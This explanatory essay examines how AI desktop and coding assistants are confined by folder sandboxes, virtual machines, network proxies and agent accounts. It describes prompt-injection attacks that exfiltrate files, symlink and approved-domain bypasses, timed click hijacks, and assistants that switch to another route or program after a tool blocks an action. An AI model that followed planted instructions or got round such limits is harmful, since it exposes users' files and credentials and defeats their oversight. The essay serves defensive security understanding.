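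4. Someone who knowingly gives access to a thing agrees to whatever the recipient then does with it.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. The third and fourth are often false.

Suppose the receipts folder also contains passwords.txt, which the employee saved there three years ago and forgot. She chose the folder, and the assistant got access to all of it, but she thought she was sharing only receipts, so the third premise fails. She may be partly to blame, because she was responsible for the folder and could have checked it, but her carelessness doesn't mean she agreed to the risk.

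The fourth premise would fail even if she had remembered the file. Opening it to see whether it is a receipt is arguably part of the job, but using one of the passwords to sign in to her bank is not. Similarly, a decorator with a house key has permission to paint the hall but not to read the post. Even opening the file would expose the passwords, because in Cowork a file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers. They would leave her computer even if Claude did nothing further with them.

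A user may turn on Full Disk Access without knowing what it covers. The first premise barely applies to her, since she flipped a switch next to a program's name and never chose a folder. The third fails more badly than before, because she has misunderstood the permission itself rather than just forgotten one file. Such users are probably common. The Eclectic Light Company says protected folders are widely misunderstood, which leads people to grant Full Disk Access unnecessarily. YousufOmar's *Tip* (2024), posted on Apple's discussion forum, recommends it as a cure for a repeated prompt, but only for trusted apps. Someone who follows that advice wants the prompt to stop, and may not have considered whether the program should be able to read her messages.

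Apple's new warnings could make the third premise true more often, but they can't make the fourth true or provide the consent of the people who wrote to her. Apple acknowledged in October that access to communication apps can compromise those people's privacy too.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Choosing a folder has to authorise something, or the assistant would need to ask about each of the 120 receipts. We can reasonably say that it authorises whatever the stated task would ordinarily require in that folder, for as long as the task lasts. On this view, an assistant told to "rename these receipts by date" may change all 120 file names, but may not delete the blurred receipts or return next month to read new ones.

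### OpenClaw's profiles

OpenClaw's three Windows profiles (Read-only, Standard and Full access) limit which kinds of action an assistant can take, whereas the grants described so far mostly limit where it can act.

The user can then adjust individual capabilities. Shivam describes a set-up in which location is always allowed but screen capture needs the user's approval each time. Someone who wants help only with files could choose Standard, which allows file editing, and switch off screen capture.

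The names could mislead, however. A Read-only agent can't alter a bank statement, but it can read one that is open on the screen. Standard lets the agent run commands, which can often do more harm than the browser control that OpenClaw reserves for Full access. A command also normally has the same permissions as the account that runs it, so the agent again has ambient authority unless something else confines it. Least privilege would require limits on both what the agent can do and where it can do it, for example permission to rename files but only in the receipts folder.

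### The smallest grants for the receipts

Neither half of the employee's job requires Full Disk Access.

| Part of the job | Smallest sufficient grant | What it still allows beyond the job |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the scans and create the spreadsheet | Read and write access to one folder that holds only the scans | Deleting or altering scans |
| Enter the expense claim | Control of the accounting program and capture of its window | Seeing other claims, and changing or submitting anything that the employee could |

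The employee can make the first grant very small by copying the 120 scans into a new folder, checking that nothing else is in it, and connecting only that folder. The assistant then has no permission to open a forgotten password file elsewhere, and if it deletes a scan, she still has the original. Whether the assistant stays inside the folder depends on how well the software enforces the limit.

For the claim, she can state the total in her request, so the assistant doesn't need access to a folder. If the form requires receipts, she can attach them herself. She can also close other windows first. Once macOS 27.3 is out, she can restrict the assistant's app to the accounting program and make it ask for permission each time.

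These steps don't limit what the assistant can do inside the program. If she is a manager who can approve her colleagues' claims, the assistant can approve them too. Her employer could restrict the assistant by giving her a second login that can draft claims but not submit or approve them.

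## How a folder boundary is enforced, and how it has failed

The employee has connected a folder that holds only copies of her receipts. For simple file operations, the harness can keep the assistant inside that folder. A tool call to read a file contains a path, so the harness can compare the path with the connected folders and refuse anything outside them. Commands are harder to confine because a renaming script could open any file on the disk once it starts, and the harness may have access only to the line of text that launches it. The program therefore has to be restricted while it runs. Vendors mainly do this with either a sandbox that the operating system enforces around commands or a virtual machine that contains only the chosen folders.

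### A sandbox around commands

Claude Code builds its sandbox from existing components, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Suppose the employee starts it in the receipts folder with the sandbox on, and Claude asks to run the renaming script:

1. The harness starts the script inside the sandbox, with a list of folders it may write to. These are the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added.
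2. The script asks the operating system to rename scan_0001.pdf. The file is in the working folder, so the operating system does it.
3. If the script tries to change a file in some other folder, the operating system refuses and the script gets an error.
4. Any program that the script launches has the same limits.
5. The script has no direct route to the internet. It can connect only through a *proxy*, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist.

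The operating system applies these limits to every command the model runs, even one that does more than its name suggests.

Anthropic's sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't work on Windows except inside a Linux subsystem. It restricts writing far more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that store passwords and keys, although a setting can block access to the user's other folders. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow the harness's permission rules instead.

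Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox in two cases. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside, and in manual mode the user decides. Users can switch off both fallbacks.

OpenAI chose stricter defaults for Codex. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Commands start with no network access and can write only to the current workspace and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the chosen rules. Read access also seems fairly open, since OpenAI offers a sample configuration for blocking it outside the workspace.

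Codex uses the same components as Claude Code on macOS and Linux, but OpenAI had to build something else for Windows. According to InfoQ (2026), commands on Windows run under separate accounts created for the sandbox, and firewall rules control their network access. This design resembles the agent accounts that Microsoft is developing for Windows. OpenAI also has a fallback that doesn't use separate accounts, but its network isolation is weaker.

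Both products stop commands from changing certain files, even inside the working folder. These include the assistant's own settings, because a command that could edit them might gain more access the next time the assistant starts.

### A virtual machine with only the chosen folders

Anthropic designed Cowork for people who can't be expected to read commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that these users shouldn't have to judge exceptions to a boundary, so the boundary should have none. The first version of Cowork therefore ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

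The virtual machine ran Linux and had its own disk. When the user chose a folder, the desktop app *mounted* it, making the folder appear inside the virtual machine while the files stayed where they were. If a command renamed a receipt inside the virtual machine, the real file was renamed too. The employee's tax returns were not in a mounted folder, so a command searching for them would have found nothing. The app also mounted a folder of Claude's settings, but it kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, in the real computer's password store.

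The programmer Simon Willison noticed signs of this design when he tried Cowork at launch. Claude's first command searched for blog drafts in a location that didn't match the real disk, which suggested that Anthropic was mounting the folder into a contained environment.

The virtual machine limits reading as strictly as writing, because it contains only the user files that the app mounts. Claude Code's sandbox starts with access to the whole disk and blocks some uses of it, so a default that is too permissive exposes files. A virtual machine takes longer to start, however, and its separation from the real computer depends on the *hypervisor*, the software that runs it. A flaw in the hypervisor could let code out onto the real computer.

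### Read-only, no-delete and misleading links

Anthropic built three mount modes for Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. If the employee wanted only the spreadsheet, the assistant could have read-only access to the scans and write its output to a second folder. Renaming the scans requires write access, so the no-delete mode would be the natural choice for that. This mode presumably wouldn't stop the assistant from overwriting a scan, which would destroy the original if there were no copy. In Codex, permission to write to a folder includes permission to delete from it. Anthropic also says that Claude always asks the user before permanently deleting files in Cowork, regardless of the mount mode.

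Any folder limit can fail if the folder contains a *symbolic link*, a shortcut that redirects programs to another location. Suppose the receipts folder contains a link called "old" that leads to the employee's tax folder. The path receipts/old/2024.pdf begins with the name of the permitted folder, so software that checks only the text of the path will approve it. When the assistant opens the file, the operating system follows the link and opens a tax return instead. To prevent this, the software must follow any links first and then check whether the real location is inside the permitted folder.

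Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes this order of checking for a version of the desktop app in which administrators limit which folders users may attach. In Cowork projects, the app also does not mount a folder if its path follows a link inside another connected folder to a location outside that folder.

*Hard links* are more difficult to handle because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no redirection to follow and nothing to show which name is the original. Anthropic stops commands from creating hard links in connected folders, probably for this reason. As a result, some ordinary commands for copying files or unpacking archives report errors there.

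### Why network limits matter as much

Even a perfect folder boundary would not protect the receipts if the assistant could contact any address on the internet. Hidden instructions in one scan might cause it to send the other 119 to a stranger. A network limit is also weak without a file limit, because a command that can change any file could regain network access by altering one that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore says that a sandbox needs both limits.

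An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why file and network limits should not depend on the model's judgement. A researcher sent an employee a prompt, disguised as a routine request from a colleague, to paste into Claude Code. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of Anthropic's 25 runs. This result comes from a single prompt written to deceive, so it isn't a general success rate. Because the instruction came from the user, the safeguards that look for suspicious content had nothing unusual to detect. A file limit that covered the credentials or a network limit that blocked the address would still have stopped the theft.

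Claude Code's network allowlist starts empty, and in manual mode the user decides whether to allow each new domain when a command first needs it. Codex's commands start with no network access, but a user who turns it on without adding any domain rules gives them access to the whole internet.

Private files can also leak through domains on an allowlist. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks traffic based on the destination's name and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload of private files. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make leaks possible. OpenAI also says that its domain rules don't determine whether an approved destination is trustworthy.

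In Cowork, the network settings don't apply to Claude's web search and web page tools, to connectors, or to its work in the Chrome browser. Claude can therefore send an email through a connector even when the code it writes has no internet access.

### A leak through an approved domain

Security researchers found a serious gap in Cowork's network limits two days after Anthropic released it in January 2026. As Willison (2026) explained in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's domain to work.

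PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack on a connected folder of confidential property documents. The researchers gave Claude another file containing hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to an account the attacker controlled. The proxy allowed the upload because the account was with Anthropic, whose domain was approved. Cowork never prompted the user to approve anything.

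The folder boundary worked throughout, since Claude took only a file that the user had shared. The network filter also worked as Anthropic had built it, but its design was flawed because it treated a domain as one destination, when anyone can open an account there.

PromptArmor says another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Anthropic's account of the incident, published in May, credits an outside disclosure but doesn't mention the earlier report.

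To fix the leak, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to that session, so an upload with anyone else's credentials fails. The fix covers only Anthropic's domain, so the same kind of leak may be possible through a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account, if an administrator approves that site. Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating the approval of a domain as permission to use every function available there.

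### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code's boundary failed in a different way, by taking effect too late. Programmers often download project folders written by strangers, and these can include settings that make Claude Code run commands automatically. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a new folder.

In the affected versions, the assistant read the project's settings at startup, before asking for the user's consent. A programmer who downloaded a stranger's project just to inspect it could end up running the stranger's command without agreeing to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user consented. The command sandbox does not protect against this, because automatic commands of this type run outside it with the user's full access.

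Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before it reads or runs the project's configuration. Similarly, Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, depending on the set-up.

A milder version of the problem lasted longer. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's choice never to let Claude Code rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In both cases, the rules for confining the assistant came partly from the folder it was working in, which an attacker might have created.

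### Cowork's move to the cloud

Anthropic has changed where Cowork runs twice in its first year, and each change altered what enforces the folder boundary.

| Version | Where the agent loop runs | Where Claude's code runs | What limits access to local files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original local version | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | In the same virtual machine | The virtual machine contains only mounted folders |
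| Later local version | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | The virtual machine limits code, and the app's permission checks limit file tools |
| Cloud sessions | On Anthropic's servers | On Anthropic's servers | The desktop app checks each request against the connected folders |

In Claude Code, the harness sits outside the sandbox, so a user who is tired of prompts can let a command run outside the sandbox. The original version of Cowork was strongly protected against this because no component outside the virtual machine had the authority to make such an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Claude couldn't respond at all, even to help find the fault.

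Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and left only the code inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines whatever Claude runs. That is true of code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's direct reading and writing of files also moved outside and now relies on permission checks in the app. The app runs as the user and may be able to reach much more than the connected folders, so a mistake in its path checks could expose a file that the original virtual machine would never have contained. Extensions that run on the user's computer also moved outside, and they have the same access as any other program the user installs.

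Anthropic launched cloud sessions in beta on 7 July 2026, starting with the Max plan, according to its release notes (2026). Since 6 October, new desktop tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud, while tasks already started on users' computers continue to run there. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that people with the merged version of Claude can't choose to run tasks locally. Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can turn cloud sessions off and keep the existing desktop version.

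The move protects the user's computer from the code that Claude writes, because that code no longer runs there. Each session gets a temporary environment that can't reach the user's home or office network, and Anthropic destroys it afterwards. All the environment's traffic must go through a proxy outside it, where Claude's code can't reconfigure the proxy.

The drawback of a cloud session is that the local files Claude opens go to Anthropic's servers. This makes little difference for the receipts, because the model has to see every scan and runs in Anthropic's data centre even in a local session. It matters more for data that only a script needs to read. If the employee wanted the total of a payroll file with 40,000 rows, a local script could add up the figures and pass only the total to the model. In a cloud session, the file has to leave her computer. Anyone whose contract forbids that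 can't use a cloud session for the work.

A remote session can also reach a connected folder whenever the desktop app is open and online. Anthropic advises people with managed work computers to consider whether this access is appropriate. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside these sessions.

### What stays exposed inside the folder

A working folder boundary keeps Claude's code from changing files outside the folder, and a virtual machine also keeps the code from reading them. The boundary does not protect files inside the folder, so a forgotten passwords.txt there would be as accessible as the receipts.

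Codex lets users block files in a folder it can otherwise access. They can block a particular file, or every file whose name fits a pattern, such as those ending in ".env", where programmers often keep passwords. This works for a programmer who knows what such files are called, but it wouldn't help someone who has forgotten that the file is there.

A sandbox also cannot control what happens when someone later uses a file the assistant wrote. OpenAI warns that other people or programs may run such files outside the sandbox, where its limits don't apply. Even a spreadsheet can carry this risk if it contains *macros*, small programs stored in the document. Cowork asks the user for permission each time she opens an Office file of a type that can contain macros. The employee can avoid the problem by asking for an ordinary .xlsx file, which can hold the formula for her total but no macros.

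## Confining an assistant that uses the screen, or both routes

A folder boundary works because the operating system can identify file requests from the assistant's own code. On a shared desktop, the assistant acts through other programs. When it clicks "Submit" in an accounting program, that program sends the claim with the employee's login and permissions, and the operating system cannot distinguish this from the program's normal use.

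Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, because it has rights that someone else can get it to misuse. Most desktop programs can be misused this way. The browser may hold the employee's logins to her email and bank, and the file manager can delete any file she can. A sandbox around the assistant's own code doesn't help when the assistant gets other programs to act for it. The operating system can't simply remove these programs' rights, because the employee needs them for her work. Vendors therefore limit which programs an assistant may use, or give it its own desktop.

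### Approving and blocking programs

Claude's approvals and blocklist apply to whole programs, which is often too broad. Approving the accounting program allows the assistant to submit a claim as well as draft one. Approving a browser could cover every site where the employee is signed in, unless the vendor adds separate rules for websites. Approving Terminal effectively lets the assistant run commands with all her file permissions.

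A blocklist lets the user decide in advance which programs the assistant can't use. Anthropic says its system automatically denies any request from Claude to use a blocked program, so the user can't approve one by mistake in the middle of a task. But the user has to think of every program that needs blocking, and blocking a bank's desktop app doesn't block the bank's website in the browser.

Neither control covers what happens after a click, so a link in an approved email program can open Chrome without approval. The email program passes the address to the operating system, which opens the browser. Claude never asks to use Chrome, so there is no request to refuse, and Anthropic can only hide the window from Claude.

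Hiding the window keeps the contents of the page from Claude, but Chrome still loads the page and may use a saved login. Some links take effect as soon as they open, for example by confirming a subscription. The address can also carry information to whoever runs the site. Similarly, a button in the accounting program that emails a claim could start the email program.

Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid certain actions, such as trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but tells users not to rely on this training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps. It recommends keeping Claude out of banking, healthcare and government apps, and strongly advises against using screen control in apps that contain other people's personal information. That warning may cover an accounting program that shows colleagues' expenses, so using screen control for even the employee's modest expense claim may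 go against Anthropic's advice.

### A desktop of its own

An assistant with a separate desktop sees only the windows open there. Its screenshots can't capture a message to an employee from her manager, and it can't read what the employee has copied to her clipboard. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) argues that this separation also reduces the risk of fake windows and of one session sending keystrokes or clicks to another.

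A virtual machine separates the two more strongly, and it doesn't have to run on the user's computer. Microsoft sells Windows 365 for Agents, in which the agent works on a cloud PC that the customer's IT department manages. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over the agent, the impact stays within that disposable machine.

Running the assistant on a cloud PC protects the employee's computer but not the accounts the assistant signs in to. To enter the expense claim, the assistant needs the accounting program installed on the cloud PC and some way to sign in. Once she gives it her password, the accounting system treats whatever it does as her work. A false claim would remain in her employer's books after the cloud PC was deleted.

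Isolation also makes an assistant less useful for work on the user's own machine, and Meta's Mac app lets Muse operate outside its virtual machine for such work.

### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft has built two systems that give an agent its own Windows account. The first, the agent workspace, reached volunteer testers in late 2025. It runs in a separate Windows session, so the agent can use programs on its own desktop while the user works on another. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the separate account distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft also promised to defend the workspace as a security boundary, which should mean treating an escape as a flaw to fix.

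However, the file permissions are coarse. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice covers all six folders together. If the receipts are in Documents, sharing them this way also shares the employee's photos.

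By default, the agent can also use any program installed for all users of the computer and any folder open to all of them. The employee could therefore put copies of her receipts in a public folder and refuse access to the other six, but anyone else with an account on the computer might then be able to open the receipts too.

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the PC. Microsoft's page, last updated in December 2025, calls it a preview. On 5 October 2026, Shivam still described agent accounts and workspaces as in development.

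Two days later, Microsoft released the second system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), for general use. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and MXC enforces the list. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, stresses that the agent can't change the list to give itself more access.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four kinds of container. The lightest, the process container, confines code and has no desktop of its own. The session container gives an agent its own account, desktop and clipboard. In June, Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first. By October, IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* was describing the session container as the option for agents that need a graphical interface.

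Clubic points out that MXC protects only the tasks that an agent's developer chooses to run inside it. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex already support it, and Microsoft expects Claude Code to follow. But a developer may put an agent's code in a process container and still let the agent click on the user's ordinary desktop, where the container has no effect.

Microsoft's tools for supervising containers are also more developed for code than for the screen. Developers can get a report of every access that a process container on Windows refused, but they can't get one for a session container. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that companies would "soon" be able to set central policies for process containers. Microsoft has also promised that its identity service, Entra, will soon help companies distinguish agents' activity from people's.

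Separate accounts do have one big advantage over program approvals, because Windows checks the account's permissions whenever a program running under it opens a file. If the agent's account has no access to the tax folder, the agent can't open a tax return with a command or through a spreadsheet program's "Open" dialog.

### Two ways to delete a receipt

An assistant that shares the employee's account and desktop has no such common check. Suppose her settings let it rename scans but not delete them, and its file tool enforces this. The assistant decides to remove some blurred scans, and the file tool blocks the deletion. If she has also approved the file manager, the assistant can still select the scans in a window and press Delete. The result is the same as if the file tool had deleted them, yet the assistant has broken no rule that the software enforces.

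Other rules have the same weakness:

| Rule on one route | Another way to get the same effect |
|---|---|
| Commands can't read the tax folder | Open a tax return from the spreadsheet program and take a screenshot |
| Commands have no internet access | Attach the scans to a message in the email program |
| The assistant can't use the accounting program's window | Change the claim with a script, if the program keeps its data in a file on this computer |

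All of this can happen without an attacker, because an assistant that gets an error may look for another way to finish the job. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites HarnessSecurity-Bench, a benchmark that reports alternative paths through permitted tools after a command is restricted.

It is safer to put the check where the effect happens than to write a rule for every route, which would be tedious and could easily miss one. File permissions on a separate account stop a deletion whichever program attempts it. A draft-only login makes the accounting system reject a submission, whether it comes from a window or a script. Many programs don't offer permissions this specific, though, and two research projects have tried to add them from outside.

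### CSAgent: rules that depend on the task

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, start from the problem that the same action can be safe in one task and harmful in another. A sandbox usually allows or forbids an action whatever the task. Their system, CSAgent, has separate rules for each reason a user might have for an action. One of their examples is deleting a file:

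- If the user wants to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough.
- If she wants to remove a particular file, she must have named it in her request, and the system must not need it.
- If she wants to tidy up a large batch, the files must be verified duplicates or outdated versions, and a recent backup must exist.

A language model drafts the rules before anyone uses the agent, and developers can review and correct them. Gong and colleagues prefer this to generating new rules for each request because models are inconsistent. When they had a model generate rules for the same functions several times, the results had an average similarity score of only 0.76, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

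When the user makes a request, a second language model picks out her likely intentions while the agent plans its work. A service in the operating system then checks each action against the relevant rules and lets it run only if it satisfies all of them. If the action breaks a rule, the service can ask the user or tell the agent what went wrong. For the receipts, one rule might allow the assistant to submit a claim only if the total matches the figure in the employee's request.

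CSAgent treats commands, calls to a program's API (its direct interface for other software) and clicks as functions, so that rules can cover all three. Commands and API calls usually have names and documentation, but a click has only a position, so CSAgent looks up which button is there and what it does. Gong and colleagues analysed the source code of Android apps to find out what their buttons do. The employee's accounting program would need similar analysis, which an outsider may be unable to do if the program's maker keeps the code private.

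Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. It increased the time agents took by an average of 6.83% and reduced their utility on the tasks by 9.33%. The delay is small, but the loss of utility could tempt people to switch the protection off.

These tests give little evidence about assistants that can switch routes, because Gong and colleagues used separate sets of tasks for agents that use commands, APIs and the screen. CSAgent keeps separate rules for each application and function. If an assistant can submit a claim by button or by command, someone has to write rules for both and make sure they agree. The system also depends on the second model correctly identifying what the user wants, and Gong and colleagues concede that its choices aren't always accurate.

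### Cross-interface authorization

Zhu and Wang deal directly with assistants that change routes. Their protocol gives every action a description that doesn't depend on how the assistant performs it. Suppose the employee has allowed the assistant to submit one claim for $1,860, and the assistant is about to do it through the accounting program's window:

1. *Translate the action.* The guard turns the submitted form into a description of its effect: who is acting, what the operation is, which claim it affects, the amount, and so on. There are ten fields in all. Any value that the program would fill in by default has to appear in the description, and the guard refuses an action it can't translate.
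2. *Approve it for one route.* The guard compares the description with what the employee allowed. If they match, it issues a single-use ticket for submitting this claim through the window, which also records the current state of the claim.
3. *Recheck just before it takes effect.* The guard translates the action again and compares it with the ticket. It refuses if the claim has changed in the meantime, if the employee's permission has expired, or if the assistant is now using another route.
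4. *Require a receipt.* The accounting system returns a record of what it changed. The guard reports success only if the record matches the approved effect.

If the assistant tries to use the window's ticket for a command, the guard cancels the ticket and the assistant has to apply for a new one. This is because the two routes may fill in different defaults, even though the same policy covers both. For example, the window might charge the claim to the employee's own department, while the command charges it to head office.

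The receipt matters most when something goes wrong. If the accounting system accepts the claim but its reply gets lost, the assistant might assume the submission failed and send the claim again. Under the protocol, a missing receipt makes the outcome "indeterminate", and someone has to check what happened. Every attempt at the same request carries the same identifier, so a second attempt by another route can't create a duplicate claim.

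The guard also checks for combinations of permitted actions that amount to something the user didn't permit. If the assistant reads a confidential salary list through a file tool and then tries to send the figures to an outsider through an email window, the guard treats the two steps together as a disclosure and blocks the email unless the user has permitted that disclosure.

To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang generated 1,732 scenarios, covering 12 kinds of effect and five kinds of interface, and worked out in advance what the guard should do in each. They then compared the full protocol with partial versions. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right answer in 33.3% of the scenarios, and applying one policy to all interfaces raised this to 83.1%. The full protocol gave the right answer in every scenario, including the remaining 292, which involved a change of route, a change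 of state after approval, or a harmful combination of steps.

The perfect score mainly shows that the software does what its design requires. Zhu and Wang built the scenarios from the same definitions as the protocol and ran them in a simulation, without a working assistant or a real accounting program. The percentages also depend on how many scenarios of each type they included, so a guard on the screen wouldn't necessarily stop a third of real attacks. Zhu and Wang have not released their code or test records, so the results are hard for others to check.

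Zhu and Wang also prove that, under stated assumptions, an assistant can't get around a refusal by switching interfaces. The proofs hold only for routes listed in advance. If the accounting program has an import feature that nobody listed, the guarantee doesn't cover claims submitted through it. When someone finds such a route, the operator has to add it to a new version of the list, and tickets issued under the old version stop working.

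This is a serious limitation for file-level assistants, which often work by writing their own scripts, because the protocol can't determine the effects of an arbitrary script. Zhu and Wang recommend either offering the assistant a fixed set of well-defined operations or leaving command access outside the guarantee. A fixed set of operations removes much of the flexibility that made the assistant useful for the receipts, while excluding command access from the guarantee means the protocol doesn't cover one of the two main routes.

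The screen is also difficult because, under the protocol, a window supplies a form with named values, while a screen-controlling assistant supplies only clicks and keystrokes. Something has to translate between them, and the accounting program has to provide receipts that the guard can trust. Copying through the clipboard, taking screenshots and sharing files between programs would each need further rules.

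### Keeping the two jobs apart

The employee can avoid much of this problem by never giving the assistant both routes at once. For the renaming and the spreadsheet, she can connect the folder of copied scans and turn off "Enable computer use" in Claude's settings. The assistant then can't use a file manager window to get around a limit on its file tool. For the claim, she can turn screen control back on, start a new session with no folder connected, and approve only the accounting program.

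That program's "Open" dialog may still let the assistant reach other files on her computer. A separate Windows account for the assistant would prevent this, as long as she doesn't give the account access to her own folders.

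## Hidden instructions in files and on screens

When an assistant reads a receipt for an employee, the shop's text enters the same prompt as her request. The model has to work out which text to obey, and sometimes it wrongly obeys the shop's. It then uses the employee's permissions on behalf of someone who has none, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler could write to the system folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

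Hardy's solution was to pass a file's name together with the permission to use it, much as an "Open" dialog does. Sentences in a prompt come with no such permission. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) makes the same point about clicks, which include nothing to show who authorised them.

### Where hostile text gets in

Even a file name can contain instructions for a file-level assistant. The assistant sees the names whenever it lists a folder, and whoever sends the employee a file chooses its name.

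Documents can also contain characters that the computer stores but doesn't display. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested attacks both as plain text and in files that the agent had to read. Attacks using invisible characters succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) when they came from a file, and in none as plain text. The plainest attack wording succeeded in under 6% of runs either way. These counts come from a rule-based judge that may overcount successes. For obfuscated instructions, it counted 13.6% of runs as full successes, while a language model judge counted about 9%.

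Shared add-ons called *skills* were another weak point in that test. Attacks through them succeeded 14.3% of the time as text and 16.0% from files. Skills are supposed to contain instructions, so it is reasonable for a model to follow them.

Checking a tool doesn't make the content it loads safe. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then puts a stranger's document, which contains instructions, directly into the prompt. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it. Text that gets into an assistant's memory, or into the file of lasting rules that its harness loads at startup, is loaded again in every later session.

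An attacker may be able to use source code instead of add-ons or settings files. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spread instructions through the source code of a software library. When someone asked Claude Code or Codex, running in its automatic approval mode, to check the library for security problems, the instructions led the assistant to run the attacker's code.

A screen-controlling assistant reads whatever appears in its screenshots, including web pages, adverts, messages and comments in a form. Notifications are a particular problem because anyone who can message the employee can make text appear while the assistant is working in another program. Even if she has approved only the accounting program, it may contain text that other people wrote.

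Characters that don't display won't appear in a screenshot, but the model might still read text that is too small or faint for a person to notice. Assistants that work in a browser often read the page's underlying text as well, which includes the undisplayed characters.

Researchers have studied some of these entry points much more than others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found many tests of attacks through user requests and tool results, but few of attacks through messages between agents. The papers also covered text and code more than images, so there is less evidence about screenshots. Most of the attacks reviewed needed no access to the model's internals.

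The user may not notice a successful attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that an attack could succeed without leaving a trace in the assistant's final answer, if the assistant then returned to the user's task. The employee could therefore get a correct spreadsheet from an assistant that had also followed an attacker's instructions. The tests covered only single requests, and in a longer conversation she might notice the problem later.

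### When the screen changes before the click

A screen can misdirect an assistant without containing any instructions. Several seconds can pass between the screenshot and the click, and if the screen changes in that time, the click lands on whatever is there now. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

A page can change just before an agent clicks, even with no attacker involved. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the Forbes homepage loading an advert over the spot where an agent was about to click. A hostile site can time such a change deliberately, without access to the user's computer. Filters that look for planted instructions won't help, because this attack doesn't use any.

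Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change:

- *Layout.* A pop-up or advert moves into the place of the intended button. Agents that clicked by position failed here. Those that acted on a named page element often resisted, because if the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else.
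- *Data.* An agent told to buy a ticket for no more than $600 sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 before it clicks. Naming the button doesn't help, since it is still the right button.
- *Expiry.* A one-time code runs out while the model is thinking, and the agent may keep trying again.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action on an ordinary desktop. With Claude Opus 4.6, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds across ten tasks and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then had a hidden window appear over the target during the delay. The window received Claude's click in all 45 trials, 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. Xu had positioned the window for Claude, and the other models aimed slightly lower. A small banner in the corner of the screen received none of Claude's clicks.

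This attack assumes that the attacker already runs a program in the user's session. Such a program could probably read many of her files without the assistant, although the attacker might still gain from getting the assistant to press a button in an account where she is signed in. Jiang and colleagues' attack is easier to carry out because the assistant only has to visit a page.

Both papers propose checking for changes just before the click. Xu's version compares the current screen with the earlier screenshot, which takes less than a tenth of a second. It caught all 180 window attacks but almost none of the attacks that changed a web page without changing its appearance. Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure and stop the action if anything relevant has changed. This reduces the exposed period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but can't eliminate it.

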